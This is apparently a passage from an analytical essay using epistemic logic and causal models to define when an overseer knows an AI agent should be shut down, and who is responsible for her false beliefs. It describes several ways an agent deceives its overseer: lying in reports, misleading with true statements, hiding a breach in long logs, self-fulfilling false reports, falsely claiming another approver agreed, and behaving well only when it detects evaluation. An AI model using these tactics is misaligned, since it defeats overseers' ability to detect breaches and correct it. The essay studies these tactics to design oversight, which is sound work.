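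Jackson also gave a well-known argument against judging acts by all the facts, which Mason discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. A doctor called Jill can give her patient one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will partially relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that A isn't the best drug given all the facts.

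Overseers are in Jill's position when they can pause a system to inspect it. Suppose an inspection lowers the day's value to the engineer by 0.2 and always reveals whether the day will be harmful. Inspecting every morning is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 a day, which is better than letting the agent run uninspected. Given all the facts, though, inspecting is never the best choice, because it would be better to let the agent run immediately on a harmless day and stop it immediately on a harmful one. An overseer who lacks the facts therefore can't use the facts definition to decide what to do.

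The facts definition is still a good fit for the overseer-knowledge requirement. The requirement is a test of the arrangement in which the overseer works, so it can go unmet even if she has done nothing wrong. An agent can't lower this standard by hiding evidence, because hiding the logs doesn't make the harmful days any less harmful. And if the overseer always knows whether stopping is warranted given all the facts, her own information supports the same verdict. Stopping is then better either at every point she considers possible or at none of them, so averaging over those points gives the same answer.

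However, "all the facts" shouldn't include everything that will happen later in the run. Suppose two runs are identical so far, but in one of them a power cut this afternoon will interrupt the agent halfway through a repair and ruin the payroll data. If future events counted, stopping the agent now would be warranted only in that run, and no overseer could tell the two apart. A more workable version uses the expected utility given the complete present state of the world and the AI system's policy. Overseers then don't need to foresee chance events to meet the requirement, but w still depends on what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen yet.

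### Human utility is unknown and contested

Carey and Everitt raise an objection to utility-based definitions, including their own conditions, which are "value-laden" because they include the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build a system that maximises it, and human instructions would be unnecessary or at least much less useful. But designers don't have it, and Thornley writes that there is no simple formula for what people prefer in each situation. He assumes for simplicity that everyone wants the same things, but acknowledges that this is false.

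The objection is strong against any method that takes U as an input but weaker against using U to define w, since an overseer only needs to compare two options in a particular case. The engineer doesn't need a general theory of human welfare to know that a wiped payroll server is worse than an idle agent. Carey and Everitt also think a precise definition is useful even when nobody can compute it, because it states what practical methods would have to achieve.

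People who disagree about utility may still agree about the worst cases. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that different shutdown behaviour suits different circumstances, and studies only cases where a system's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Defining w to cover only those cases would be much less controversial. But w would then be false on the morning after the agent wiped the payroll server, so this definition couldn't be the company's only standard.

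The reflection definition does not use numerical utilities. Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to, which could refer to what a deceived person wants now or what she would want if she knew the truth. The reflection definition uses what overseers would want if they knew the truth, and they can weigh privacy, cost and fairness however they think best.

However, several informed overseers may disagree even after reflection, so the definition needs a voting rule or a named decision-maker. A single overseer may also find two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions and so appear irrational. Suppose the overnight agent works well but has to read employees' private messages, and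 the engineer can't say whether this is better or worse than having no agent. Then there may be no fact about which she would choose. The company could settle such cases by making shutdown the default, so that w is true unless informed overseers would positively choose to let the agent continue.

An AI system might also change what its overseers would choose. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a reader imagines an AI whose goal is to make money for its owner, and which persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The reader asks whether the AI is earning money legitimately or bribing its owner not to press the shutdown button. The owner may know everything about the arrangement and still prefer to keep the AI running. By the reflection definition, the AI has then made shutdown unwarranted.

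Designers could use the overseers' preferences from before the system was deployed. This would stop the system from changing the standard by changing the overseers' values, but it wouldn't exclude the stipend, because the owner probably already liked money. It would also ignore cases where people have changed their minds for good reasons.

### Why the overseer's own request is circular

The request definition is appealing because it makes w depend on who is entitled to decide, and people can often agree about that even when they disagree about the decision. Anthropic's summary of the document that describes how its Claude models should behave lists "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" first. A system that follows this principle should accept a legitimate decision to stop it without demanding proof that the decision is right.

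Such a decision may be wrong. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli and colleagues showed that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a system with a good model of her preferences can serve her better by acting on them than by following her literal instructions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues more generally that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, since a system can respond to every intervention and still produce bad outcomes, or produce good outcomes on balance without responding to people at all.

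The definition has a further problem when the overseer is also the person who makes the request. Let w mean "the engineer is now asking for the agent to stop". She always knows whether she is asking, since her request is part of her own local state, so Kw_h w holds at every point, whatever the agent does. With the agent that always reports "clean", she never asks for a shutdown, so w is always false and she always knows that it is false. She therefore satisfies the requirement even though she is being deceived in the way it was supposed to detect.

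It is also useless as advice. If the engineer asks when she should stop the agent, the answer is "when you stop it".

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes a person's preference about shutdown depend on her instruction, so if she says "shut down", she prefers shutdown. It gives this instruction absolute priority over the system's other tasks. This is a reasonable rule for the AI system because a system that follows it complies without second-guessing her. The reasoning becomes circular only if we use the same rule to decide whether she was right to give the instruction.

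Thorstad's account of why a well-designed system should listen to people also assumes that whether a request is warranted depends on something other than the request itself. He argues that when people try to intervene, their attempt is a credible signal that catastrophe may follow if the system continues. A request can be evidence of danger only if people are more likely to make it when there is danger. If a request to stop were warranted simply because someone had made it, the system could learn nothing about outcomes from it.

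A separate standard also helps distinguish honest warnings from manipulation. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its button. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause it, because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is bad when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Suppose the overnight agent tells the engineer that it has damaged the payroll server, and she asks it to stop. Under the request definition, the agent made w true by telling her, whereas under the scope or facts definition, w was already true and the agent informed her of it.

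The circularity disappears if the authority is someone other than the engineer. If the company's security office decides when to stop the agent and sends its orders to the engineer, she knows whether w only if the orders reach her, and an agent that intercepts them violates the requirement. But the security office also needs a basis for its decisions, and if the agent writes the reports that the office reads, the original problem recurs there. "Legitimate" also requires that the engineer be able to tell a genuine order from a forged one.

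### Bad values and identical histories

The values definition is the only one of the six that makes the system's character the reason to stop it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. If overseers could detect harmful values directly, they could correct a system before it did any harm, whereas under the scope definition they usually have to wait for a breach. According to Lawfare, the constitution asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of its "dispositions and actions", which treats both as open to correction. But as Anthropic's list shows, w can't mean only bad values, because a well-meaning agent that misunderstands which server it is working on also needs correction.

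The main difficulty is that behaviour may never reveal a system's values. Suppose two overnight agents have stayed within their scope for 200 nights. The second would copy the payroll data to an outside server if it found a certain password unprotected, and the first would not. The password has always been protected, and the two agents have done the same things in the same circumstances, so even complete, tamper-proof logs are identical. If the second agent's disposition counts as a bad value, w is true of it and false of the first. The two histories then form a critical pair, and the engineer knows neither w nor ¬w.

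Under the scope definition, the same two histories are compatible with the requirement, because neither agent has broken a rule and w is false in both. Under the facts definition, w may differ between them even though nothing has happened yet, because the second agent has a lower expected utility if the password might be unprotected one day.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the argument for AI systems under test. He assumes that evaluators see only a finite set of interaction histories and that systems may respond to clues that they are being evaluated. He also assumes that two hypotheses about a system's alignment predict the same behaviour on all the histories the evaluators see but different behaviour elsewhere. He proves that no test based on those histories alone can tell which hypothesis is true. The proof depends mainly on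 the last assumption, and he describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge across the lava in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path where there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut, so the tests can't distinguish the two. He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when explicit signals show that it is being evaluated, which shows that ordinary training can produce such conditional behaviour.

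Evaluators can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested. The total variation distance between its behaviour in tests and in use is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. Santos-Grueiro shows that this distance is at most √(2I), so if I is 0.02, it is at most 0.2. Realistic tests help against a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. They don't help much with the agent waiting for an unprotected password, since that situation may be too rare to occur in either setting.

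One reply to the identical-history argument is that it takes remote possibilities too seriously. Thorstad makes this point against a model by Krakovna and Kramár, in which an AI system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function would make it behave in new situations. He objects that systems learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. His objection is a good reason to think that 200 nights of good conduct make bad values less likely. But it doesn't give the engineer knowledge in the sense of K, because a single possible exception defeats such knowledge. The analyst must again decide whether to include the second agent among the possible runs.

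Overseers could also look inside the system. The two agents' internal workings must differ somewhere if one would copy the data and the other wouldn't, even though their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. The argument doesn't affect the version of the requirement in the previous section that gives the overseer the system's policy, because the policy specifies what each agent would do if it found the password. Santos-Grueiro thinks evidence from inside models might solve the problem, but notes that researchers haven't yet established which internal features correspond to robustly good behaviour. Someone who replied to the stipend example suggested settling it by checking whether the AI had considered the effect on the shutdown button. But according to a later comment in the same thread, judging the purity of an agent's intentions may itself be a deep problem, since people can gain power without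 consciously seeking it.

### Using one definition to act and another to judge the rule

A company can use more than one definition. The engineer can act on the scope definition, because checking a log is enough to tell whether it is met, while the company uses the facts definition to judge whether its rules are good.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 days are harmful, as before, and that the agent breaks a rule before 8 of the harmful days and 5 of the 90 harmless ones. An engineer who always knows about breaches, and stops the agent after each one, lets it run on 85 harmless days and 2 harmful ones, for an average value of (85 − 10)/100 = +0.75 a day. An engineer who never learns of breaches lets the agent run every day and gets +0.4, while one with all the facts would get +0.9. Not knowing about breaches lowers the average by 0.35, which better monitoring could recover. The remaining 0.15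 of the gap between +0.4 and +0.9 comes from the rule itself, and the company can recover it only by changing what counts as a breach.

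## Logical models of honest, false and selective reports

So far, a report has been part of the engineer's local state each morning, and an analyst uses the set of possible runs to work out what she learns from it. Dynamic epistemic logic treats the arrival of a report as an operation that turns a model of what the listener considers possible into a new model. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains, the operators for messages stand for changes to the whole model, not for relations inside it.

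Such a model consists of situations and arrows between them. An arrow from one situation to another means that in the first, the engineer considers the second possible. She believes φ in a situation if φ is true in every situation she considers possible there. Before the morning report arrives, the model has two situations, one where the agent left its scope (w) and one where it didn't (¬w). In each she considers both possible, so she believes neither w nor ¬w.

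### A truth and two lies

The report "clean" announces ¬w. Suppose first that this announcement is true. The simplest rule for a truthful announcement is to delete every situation in which it is false. This leaves only the ¬w situation, so the engineer knows that the agent stayed within its scope.

This rule can't represent a lie, because it would delete the actual situation. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* uses a different rule, which Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed in 1997. It keeps every situation and deletes only the arrows that lead to situations where the announcement is false. If the agent left its scope and sends "clean", the rule deletes the engineer's arrows to the w situation. The actual situation is still w, but her only arrow from it leads to ¬w, so she falsely believes that the agent stayed within its scope.

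The rule deletes the same arrows whether the announcement is true or false. Van Ditmarsch writes [!φ]ψ for "after the truthful announcement that φ, ψ is true" and [¡φ]ψ for the same after a lie. His axiom for belief after a lie is

[¡φ]B_h ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_h [!φ]ψ).

When φ is false, the engineer believes ψ after the lie if and only if she believed beforehand that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. Her reasoning is sound, but she mistakes the lie for a truthful announcement.

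Now suppose an alarm went off overnight and the engineer already believes, correctly, that the agent left its scope. All her arrows lead to the w situation, and the false "clean" report deletes them all, so she no longer considers any situation possible. Since she believes whatever is true in every situation she considers possible, she believes w, ¬w and every other statement. Her beliefs are inconsistent, though the logic is not. She nevertheless satisfies the belief version of the overseer-knowledge requirement, because she believes w when it is true and ¬w when it is false. This is why the earlier proof about correct beliefs had to assume that she never believes both.

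Honest reports can cause the same breakdown. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) describes this happening when a true announcement contradicts a false belief. If the engineer wrongly believes that the night was quiet and the agent truthfully sends "breach", she also ends up believing everything. Oversight depends on true reports that correct false beliefs, so the simplest model is inadequate here.

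### Plausibility orderings

One repair is to assume what van Ditmarsch calls skeptical listeners, who ignore any announcement that contradicts what they believe. Another is to rank the situations by plausibility. The engineer then believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations and knows whatever is true in all the situations she can't rule out. After the alarm, she finds w more plausible than ¬w but can't rule out either. A report of "clean" makes ¬w more plausible to her than w without ruling out either. Her new belief is false but consistent, and later evidence can reverse it.

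| How the engineer treats a report against her belief | False "clean" when she rightly believes w | True "breach" when she wrongly believes ¬w |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it, with no plausibility ordering | believes everything | believes everything |
| Ignores it | keeps her true belief | keeps her false belief |
| Reorders the situations | acquires a false belief | acquires a true belief |

None of these policies gives the right result in both columns. Reordering also gives a lot of weight to the agent's latest message. In van Ditmarsch's version, the listener finds it most plausible that the speaker is truthful, and this takes priority over her earlier ranking of the situations. A single message from the agent therefore outweighs the alarm, however reliable the alarm is. Van Benthem and Smets note that in the classical theory of belief revision, too, the latest information can override long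 experience to the contrary. An engineer who trusts the alarm more than the agent needs a rule that also depends on the source of each message.

### False statements, lies and bluffs

In van Ditmarsch's terms, a speaker lies that φ by saying φ while believing ¬φ. A speaker who says φ and believes it is truthful, even if φ is false, and one who says φ with no belief either way is bluffing.

If the overnight agent left its scope but its log failed to record this, the agent believes it stayed within scope, so its report of "clean" is false but truthful. If the log instead records a breach that never happened, and the agent believes the log but still sends "clean", the report is a lie even though it is true. An agent that sends "clean" without checking its log is bluffing.

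According to Heidenreich's (2016) review, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, most philosophers also require that a liar address someone and intend to deceive them, but not that the lie succeed. Deception has to succeed, though it doesn't require a statement. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves intentions out.

The distinction between lies, bluffs and honest mistakes matters for repairing the agent and for deciding who is responsible for a false belief, but it does not affect what the engineer comes to believe about w. In van Ditmarsch's model, a listener who takes the speaker to be truthful changes her beliefs in the same way in all three cases.

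Silence can mislead too. Van Ditmarsch argues that an omission can be a lie if everyone knows the protocol, though some philosophers say it never is. If the company and the agent have agreed that the agent will report only breaches, saying nothing after a breach amounts to sending "clean".

### Announcers outside and inside the model

The simplest logics of announcements leave the announcer out of the model. Van Ditmarsch compares such an announcer to a god who says only true things or a devil who says only false ones. Neither can bluff or be mistaken. This model fits a tamper-proof log better than it fits the overnight agent, whose own information may be wrong.

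To represent an agent's lie, Van Ditmarsch puts the speaker inside the model. The speaker's arrows stay as they are, and the listener loses her arrows to any situation where the speaker doesn't believe what it is saying. If we instead represented the lie as the devil publicly announcing, "The agent believes that it stayed within its scope," the announcement would change everyone's arrows, including the agent's. The agent knows that it left its scope, so it would lose its only arrow and end up with inconsistent beliefs.

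The engineer then learns what the agent believes, which may not be what happened. Suppose she knows that the agent is truthful and considers three situations possible:

1. The agent left its scope and believes that it did.
2. The agent left its scope but believes that it didn't, because its log failed.
3. The agent stayed within its scope and believes that it did.

If the agent reports "breach", only the first situation remains possible, so the engineer knows w. If it reports "clean", the second and third remain possible, so she doesn't know whether w, even though the agent is honest. The same announcement from the god would have left only the third. So honest reports give the engineer the knowledge she needs only if she can also rule out that the agent is mistaken about its own conduct.

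### Misleading with the truth

An agent can also mislead the engineer with a true report. Van Benthem and Smets give an abstract example of this, which fits the overnight agent easily. Suppose the legal server and the research server are both outside the agent's scope, and an alarm reports unusual traffic. The engineer considers three explanations, from most to least plausible:

- The agent entered the legal server, so w is true.
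- The alarm was faulty and the agent stayed within its scope, so w is false.
- The agent entered the research server, so w is true.

She believes w because it is true in the most plausible case. In fact, the agent entered the research server, so her belief is correct, though for the wrong reason. The agent then reports, "I did not enter the legal server." This is true, so a check for false statements would find none. She rightly rules out the first explanation, which leaves the faulty alarm as the most plausible one. She now believes that the agent stayed within its scope, and she doesn't press the switch.

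If the engineer had known w, no true report could have had this effect. A true report may rule out some of the situations she considers possible, but it never adds any and never rules out the actual one, so w is still true in all that are left. By the same argument, she can't lose knowledge of ¬w, so a true report never stops her knowing whether w is true (Kw_h w). The argument applies only to plain facts, whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes. A true report can make her lose a belief, because belief depends only on the most plausible situations, and the report can rule out exactly those.

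Some beliefs can withstand this. Van Benthem and Smets call a belief "safe" if it is true in every situation at least as plausible as the actual one. No true report about plain facts can overturn a safe belief in a plain fact, because such a report never rules out the actual situation, and the belief is also true in every situation ranked above it. *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* relates safe belief to what the philosopher Keith Lehrer called indefeasible knowledge. If the agent had entered the legal server, the engineer's belief in w would have been safe. But she can't tell whether it is safe, because that depends on which server the agent entered.

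More information would correct her mistake. If the agent adds "I entered the research server", only that explanation remains, and she knows w. A company that wants to prevent selective reporting should therefore not only forbid false statements but also require the agent to answer the question that matters, "Did you leave your scope?"

### Reports that change their own truth

A few reports become true or false because someone makes them. "I left my scope and you don't believe it" may be true when the agent sends it. If the engineer accepts it, she believes that the agent left its scope, which makes the second half false. Logicians call such statements self-refuting. The change is harmless here because she ends up with the right belief about w.

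The opposite case, an announcement that is false beforehand and true afterwards, is more troubling. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) study such announcements in *True Lies*, and one of their examples has the form "p, or you believe that p". Suppose the agent has left its scope, the engineer is undecided about whether it has, and the agent reports, "Either I stayed within my scope, or you believe that I did." Both halves are false, so the report is false. If the engineer accepts it, she reasons, "I don't believe that it stayed within its scope, so the first half must be true." She now believes that the agent stayed within its scope, which makes the second half true. An auditor who later compares the report with the facts will find it accurate, although it was false when the agent sent it and gave the engineer a false belief.

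A plain "clean" can't do this because, as Ågotnes and colleagues note, announcing a plain fact doesn't change whether it is true. After a breach, "clean" is still false once the engineer has read it. This is another reason to define w by the agent's conduct and not by anyone's request. If "warranted" means that the engineer is asking for a shutdown, an agent can say that shutdown isn't warranted and then make that true by persuading her to withdraw her request.

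A lie can also come true because people act on it. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are unsure whether to go to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, so both go. An agent that needs two approvals could get them the same way, by falsely telling each approver that the other has already agreed.

### What each kind of report gives the overseer

Even if the engineer knew yesterday whether w was true, it may have changed by this morning, so the requirement holds only if she is told the answer again. What she can conclude depends on the report and on how she is entitled to treat it. Van Benthem and Smets distinguish hard information, which lets a listener rule situations out for good, from soft information, which only changes how plausible they are.

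| Report | Does she know whether w? | Is her belief about w correct? |
|---|---|---|
| True report of w or ¬w, as hard information | yes | yes |
| True report of w or ¬w, as soft information | no | yes |
| True report of a related fact, as hard information | only if w has the same truth value in every situation left | not always |
| False report about w that she believes | no | no |
| False report about w that she rejects because she believes the opposite | no | yes |

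The table assumes that the engineer doesn't already know whether w is true. If she does, perhaps because she has read a tamper-proof log, she can't lose that knowledge in a plausibility model even if the agent lies to her. After a breach, "clean" is false in every situation she considers possible, so reordering those situations can't make her believe it.

The second row is the most important for the requirement. As with the 200 nights of good conduct, even a long series of true reports doesn't give the engineer knowledge if the latest one could still be false. To treat the reports as hard information, an analyst has to exclude every situation in which the agent lies or is mistaken. Experiments are needed to find out how honest AI systems' reports are in practice, because logic can't establish this. To have a correct belief on a given morning, the engineer only needs to receive a true report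 that answers the right question and believe it.

### What the models leave out

Van Ditmarsch assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors. If a message is delayed, "clean" can be true when the agent sends it but false when the engineer reads it, because the agent may have left its scope in the meantime.

He also assumes fully rational listeners, who draw every conclusion that follows from what they hear and never run out of time or attention, so the length of a report makes no difference. Suppose the agent sends a truthful log of 2,000 lines, and only one line shows the breach. In the models, the engineer knows w as soon as the log arrives. If she has time to read only 100 lines chosen at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing that line, so an agent could hide a breach by including it in a long, complete report.

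The models also leave out repeated interaction. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his listeners may detect a lie but don't change their strategy afterwards, and he suggests adding a record of past lies. Without one, an engineer who catches the agent lying on Monday is just as ready to believe it on Tuesday. The models have no degrees of confidence either. In the version without plausibility, once the engineer has accepted "clean", hearing it again has no effect, whereas a real overseer might become more convinced or start to wonder why the agent keeps saying it.

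These models also represent what a report says but not why the agent chose to say it. An attentive engineer might ask why the agent mentioned only the legal server. If she knew that it denies entering the legal server only on nights when it has entered the research server, she could infer from the misleading report that w is true. The analysis of runs and policies can represent that inference because it includes the agent's rule for choosing its reports.

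## Causal and strategic tests of who is responsible for a false belief

The overseer-knowledge requirement is not met when the overnight agent lies about a breach, or when a disk fault erases part of the agent's log and the agent honestly reports "clean" after a night when it left its scope. A company deciding whether to replace the disk or the agent needs a test that distinguishes these cases.

One option is a counterfactual test. Keep everything else about the night as it was, including what the agent did and what it observed. Replace only its report with full disclosure of those observations, and ask whether the engineer would then have known whether w. Let o be what the agent observed and e the evidence that reached her from elsewhere. With full disclosure she has both, so she knows whether w if and only if w has the same truth value on every possible night with that o and e. The agent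 is responsible for her ignorance if three conditions hold:

1. She does not know whether w.
2. With o and e together, she would have known.
3. The agent had not already told her the truth about w.

The last condition protects honest agents. If the engineer can't tell a truthful agent from the inverting one, she doesn't know w even after an accurate report of "breach". She would know w under full disclosure, but only because assuming full disclosure excludes the runs with the inverting agent.

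A similar test works for beliefs. The agent is responsible for a false belief about w if full disclosure would have prevented it.

### Four cases

Suppose in each case that the agent left its scope, so w is true, and that the engineer would believe a full disclosure.

If the agent did not know about the breach, a log of everything it knew would have lacked the crucial part. The overseer still wouldn't have known w, so the agent isn't responsible for her false belief.

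If the agent knew about the breach and stayed silent, it is responsible for the overseer's ignorance, because full disclosure would have shown her the breach. If she took its silence to mean that nothing had happened, the agent is also responsible for that false belief.

If it lied and she believed it, the agent is responsible for both her ignorance and her false belief.

If the agent lied and the overseer didn't believe it, the verdict depends on her reasons. If she read a tamper-proof log, she knows w and the agent has caused no error. If she instead trusted an alarm that sometimes goes off by mistake, her belief is true but isn't knowledge. Full disclosure would have given her knowledge, so the agent is responsible for her lack of it.

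A lie that fails is still a good reason to stop using the agent. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* points out that someone who fires an empty gun he thinks is loaded can be guilty of attempted murder. The counterfactual test only identifies causes of actual errors, so the company would need a separate rule against attempts.

### Choosing the baseline

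Whether the agent is responsible for an error also depends on which baseline policy we compare its report with. The table shows the verdict under three baselines, assuming the engineer doesn't treat silence as a report of "clean".

| What the agent does after a breach | Full disclosure | Silence | Same message without any false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, but stays silent | yes | no | no |
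| Sends a false "clean", which she believes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misleads her by truthfully denying that it entered the legal server | yes | yes | no |
| Never looks at its log and stays silent | no | no | no |

The last column resembles the standard used in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. The evaluation counts false statements of fact and some misrepresentations of an agent's own abilities, but not omissions or selective quotation of true facts. This makes scoring easier, but an agent that complies with the standard can still badly mislead an overseer.

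Full disclosure is a better baseline for oversight, but it has two weaknesses. First, an agent can avoid responsibility by not looking at its log, as in the last row. To prevent this, the company could compare the agent with one that makes reasonable checks and discloses what it finds. Second, a lying agent would usually pass the test when the log is long, because an engineer with time to read only a small part of it would probably have missed the breach even with full disclosure. The baseline should therefore include a direct, truthful answer about whether the agent left its scope.

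### Two sufficient causes

Suppose the agent lies while the engineer's screen is faulty and shows "clean" whatever the agent sends. If the agent had disclosed everything, she would still have seen "clean", so by the test the agent isn't responsible. If only the screen had been repaired, it would have shown her the lie. The lie and the fault were each enough to mislead her, so changing one at a time makes neither look responsible.

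An analyst could change the lie and the screen's fault together, which shows that they are jointly responsible for the false belief but not how responsible each one is. Or she could ask whether the lie would have mattered if the screen had worked, and whether the fault would have mattered if the agent had been honest. The answer to both questions is yes, which is the most useful result for a company deciding what to repair.

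What the engineer's belief was actually based on may matter more for assigning blame. According to Heidenreich's review, many philosophers require a deceiver to provide the evidence that leads the victim to the false conclusion. In his example, an estate agent dresses like an expert, but a customer believes in his expertise only because a friend vouched for him, so the estate agent hasn't deceived the customer. By this standard, the overnight agent hasn't deceived the engineer either, because its lie never reached her.

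An investigator may have blamed the agent before learning about the screen. In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) formalise deception by action and by omission. They describe the reasoning involved as causal and "nonmonotonic", meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion.

### Deception with intent

The full-disclosure test doesn't ask why the agent reported as it did. A stricter definition comes from structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

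- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

In the sense used here, T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An engineer who would never press the switch, whatever she learned, therefore has no belief about w in this sense, so nobody can deceive her about it.

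Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would be willing to follow some other policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Its opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak, but sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats, and attacks if it retreats. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

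- Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.
- Retreating when weak, the honest policy, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.
- The honest policy would be worth 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack.

The signaller prefers always defending only because doing so prevents an attack, so it intends to prevent one. When the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller deceives the opponent.

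Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention more fully. An agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes Y only if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

In the game, the inequality is 2.9 ≤ 3. Y must also contain no more outcomes, and cover no more circumstances, than the inequality needs. This rules out side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

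Excluding side effects leaves a large gap for oversight. Suppose the overnight agent knows about a breach but deletes its logs only to free disk space, and the engineer wrongly concludes that there was no breach. The agent didn't intend her false belief, because it would have deleted the logs even if she were certain to hold that belief anyway. It is still responsible for the belief by the full-disclosure test.

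Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If every policy leads to the same outcome in some circumstance, the agent doesn't intentionally cause it there. So an agent whose model includes the possibility of screen faults doesn't intentionally cause the engineer's false belief on a morning when the screen is broken, even though it sends the same lie as on any other morning.

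Since researchers can rarely examine an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. But the test can give a wrong result if applied naively. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it, which would imply that it had intended to teach the user.

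A system can make false reports without intending to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, but never because this gives it an advantage. To test whether a real model makes false reports for an advantage, he compares false denials, which protect the gains from a trade, with false confessions, which gain nothing. Even a model that favours only false denials may have got the strategy from its prompt or training data, in which case whoever wrote the prompt or trained the model may be partly responsible.

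Other researchers leave intention out of their tests. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) omits it because the field hasn't settled whether intention is a useful concept for language models. The test in *AI Deception* (2025) is whether a signal systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Effects matter more to the engineer than intentions, since reports from an agent that flips a coin are no more useful to her than reports from one that lies. But intention matters more for predicting what an agent will do after a repair, because one that misleads her to avoid shutdown may look for another way to do it.

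### A duty to warn

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, less than two months after telling a university psychiatrist that he meant to murder her. Her parents could have taken her away but didn't know when she would be in danger, which the university could estimate. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, use the case to define a kind of responsibility that requires neither lying nor intent. Like the engineer who doesn't know which server to restore, the parents didn't know which action would work, but the university did.

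A group C is responsible in this sense for an outcome φ, with respect to a group D, if φ happened and C knew how D could have prevented it. Formally, D must have had one action that would have prevented φ in every starting state that C could not distinguish from the actual one. Suppose the overnight agent knows that one of its jobs will wipe the payroll server at noon, and that the engineer could prevent this by pressing the switch. If she doesn't press it and the server is wiped, the agent is responsible.

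Naumov and Tao count only knowledge held beforehand, because they think nobody should be blamed for something they learned how to prevent only afterwards. The California Supreme Court went further in 1976, ruling that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards "should determine", that a patient is dangerous has a duty to protect the intended victim. A similar standard for AI systems would cover the agent that never looks at its log.

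The definition doesn't depend on whether C gave a warning, so the agent would count as responsible even if it had warned the engineer and she had ignored it. An analyst can fix this by also requiring that the engineer did not know how to prevent the outcome herself. If C is responsible, the definition also applies to any larger group that includes C, such as the agent together with an uninvolved colleague. Naumov and Tao therefore show several ways to pick out a smallest responsible group, such as the smallest that knew how D could have prevented the outcome, or the smallest that knew how anyone could have.

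### Banning the power to deceive

A company could instead restrict what the agent is able to do. The formula

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(w ∧ B_h ¬w)

means that the agent has no strategy that guarantees that, at some time (F), stopping is warranted but the overseer believes that it isn't. Wang gives statements of this kind their own operator, Iab_C φ, which means that group C is unable to ensure φ. The operator covers a single step and his logic has no operators for time, knowledge or belief, so the formula goes beyond it, but several of his results carry over.

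Being unable to guarantee a false belief is much weaker than never causing one. Suppose the agent leaves its scope every night and always reports "clean". Each morning the engineer has a 1% chance of reading a tamper-proof log, and otherwise she believes the report. She might happen to read the log every morning, so the agent can't guarantee a false belief and therefore satisfies the ban. Yet the chance that it deceives her at least once in three days is 1 − 0.01³, or 99.9999%. Wang similarly warns that a system's inability to guarantee harm isn't a complete safety guarantee.

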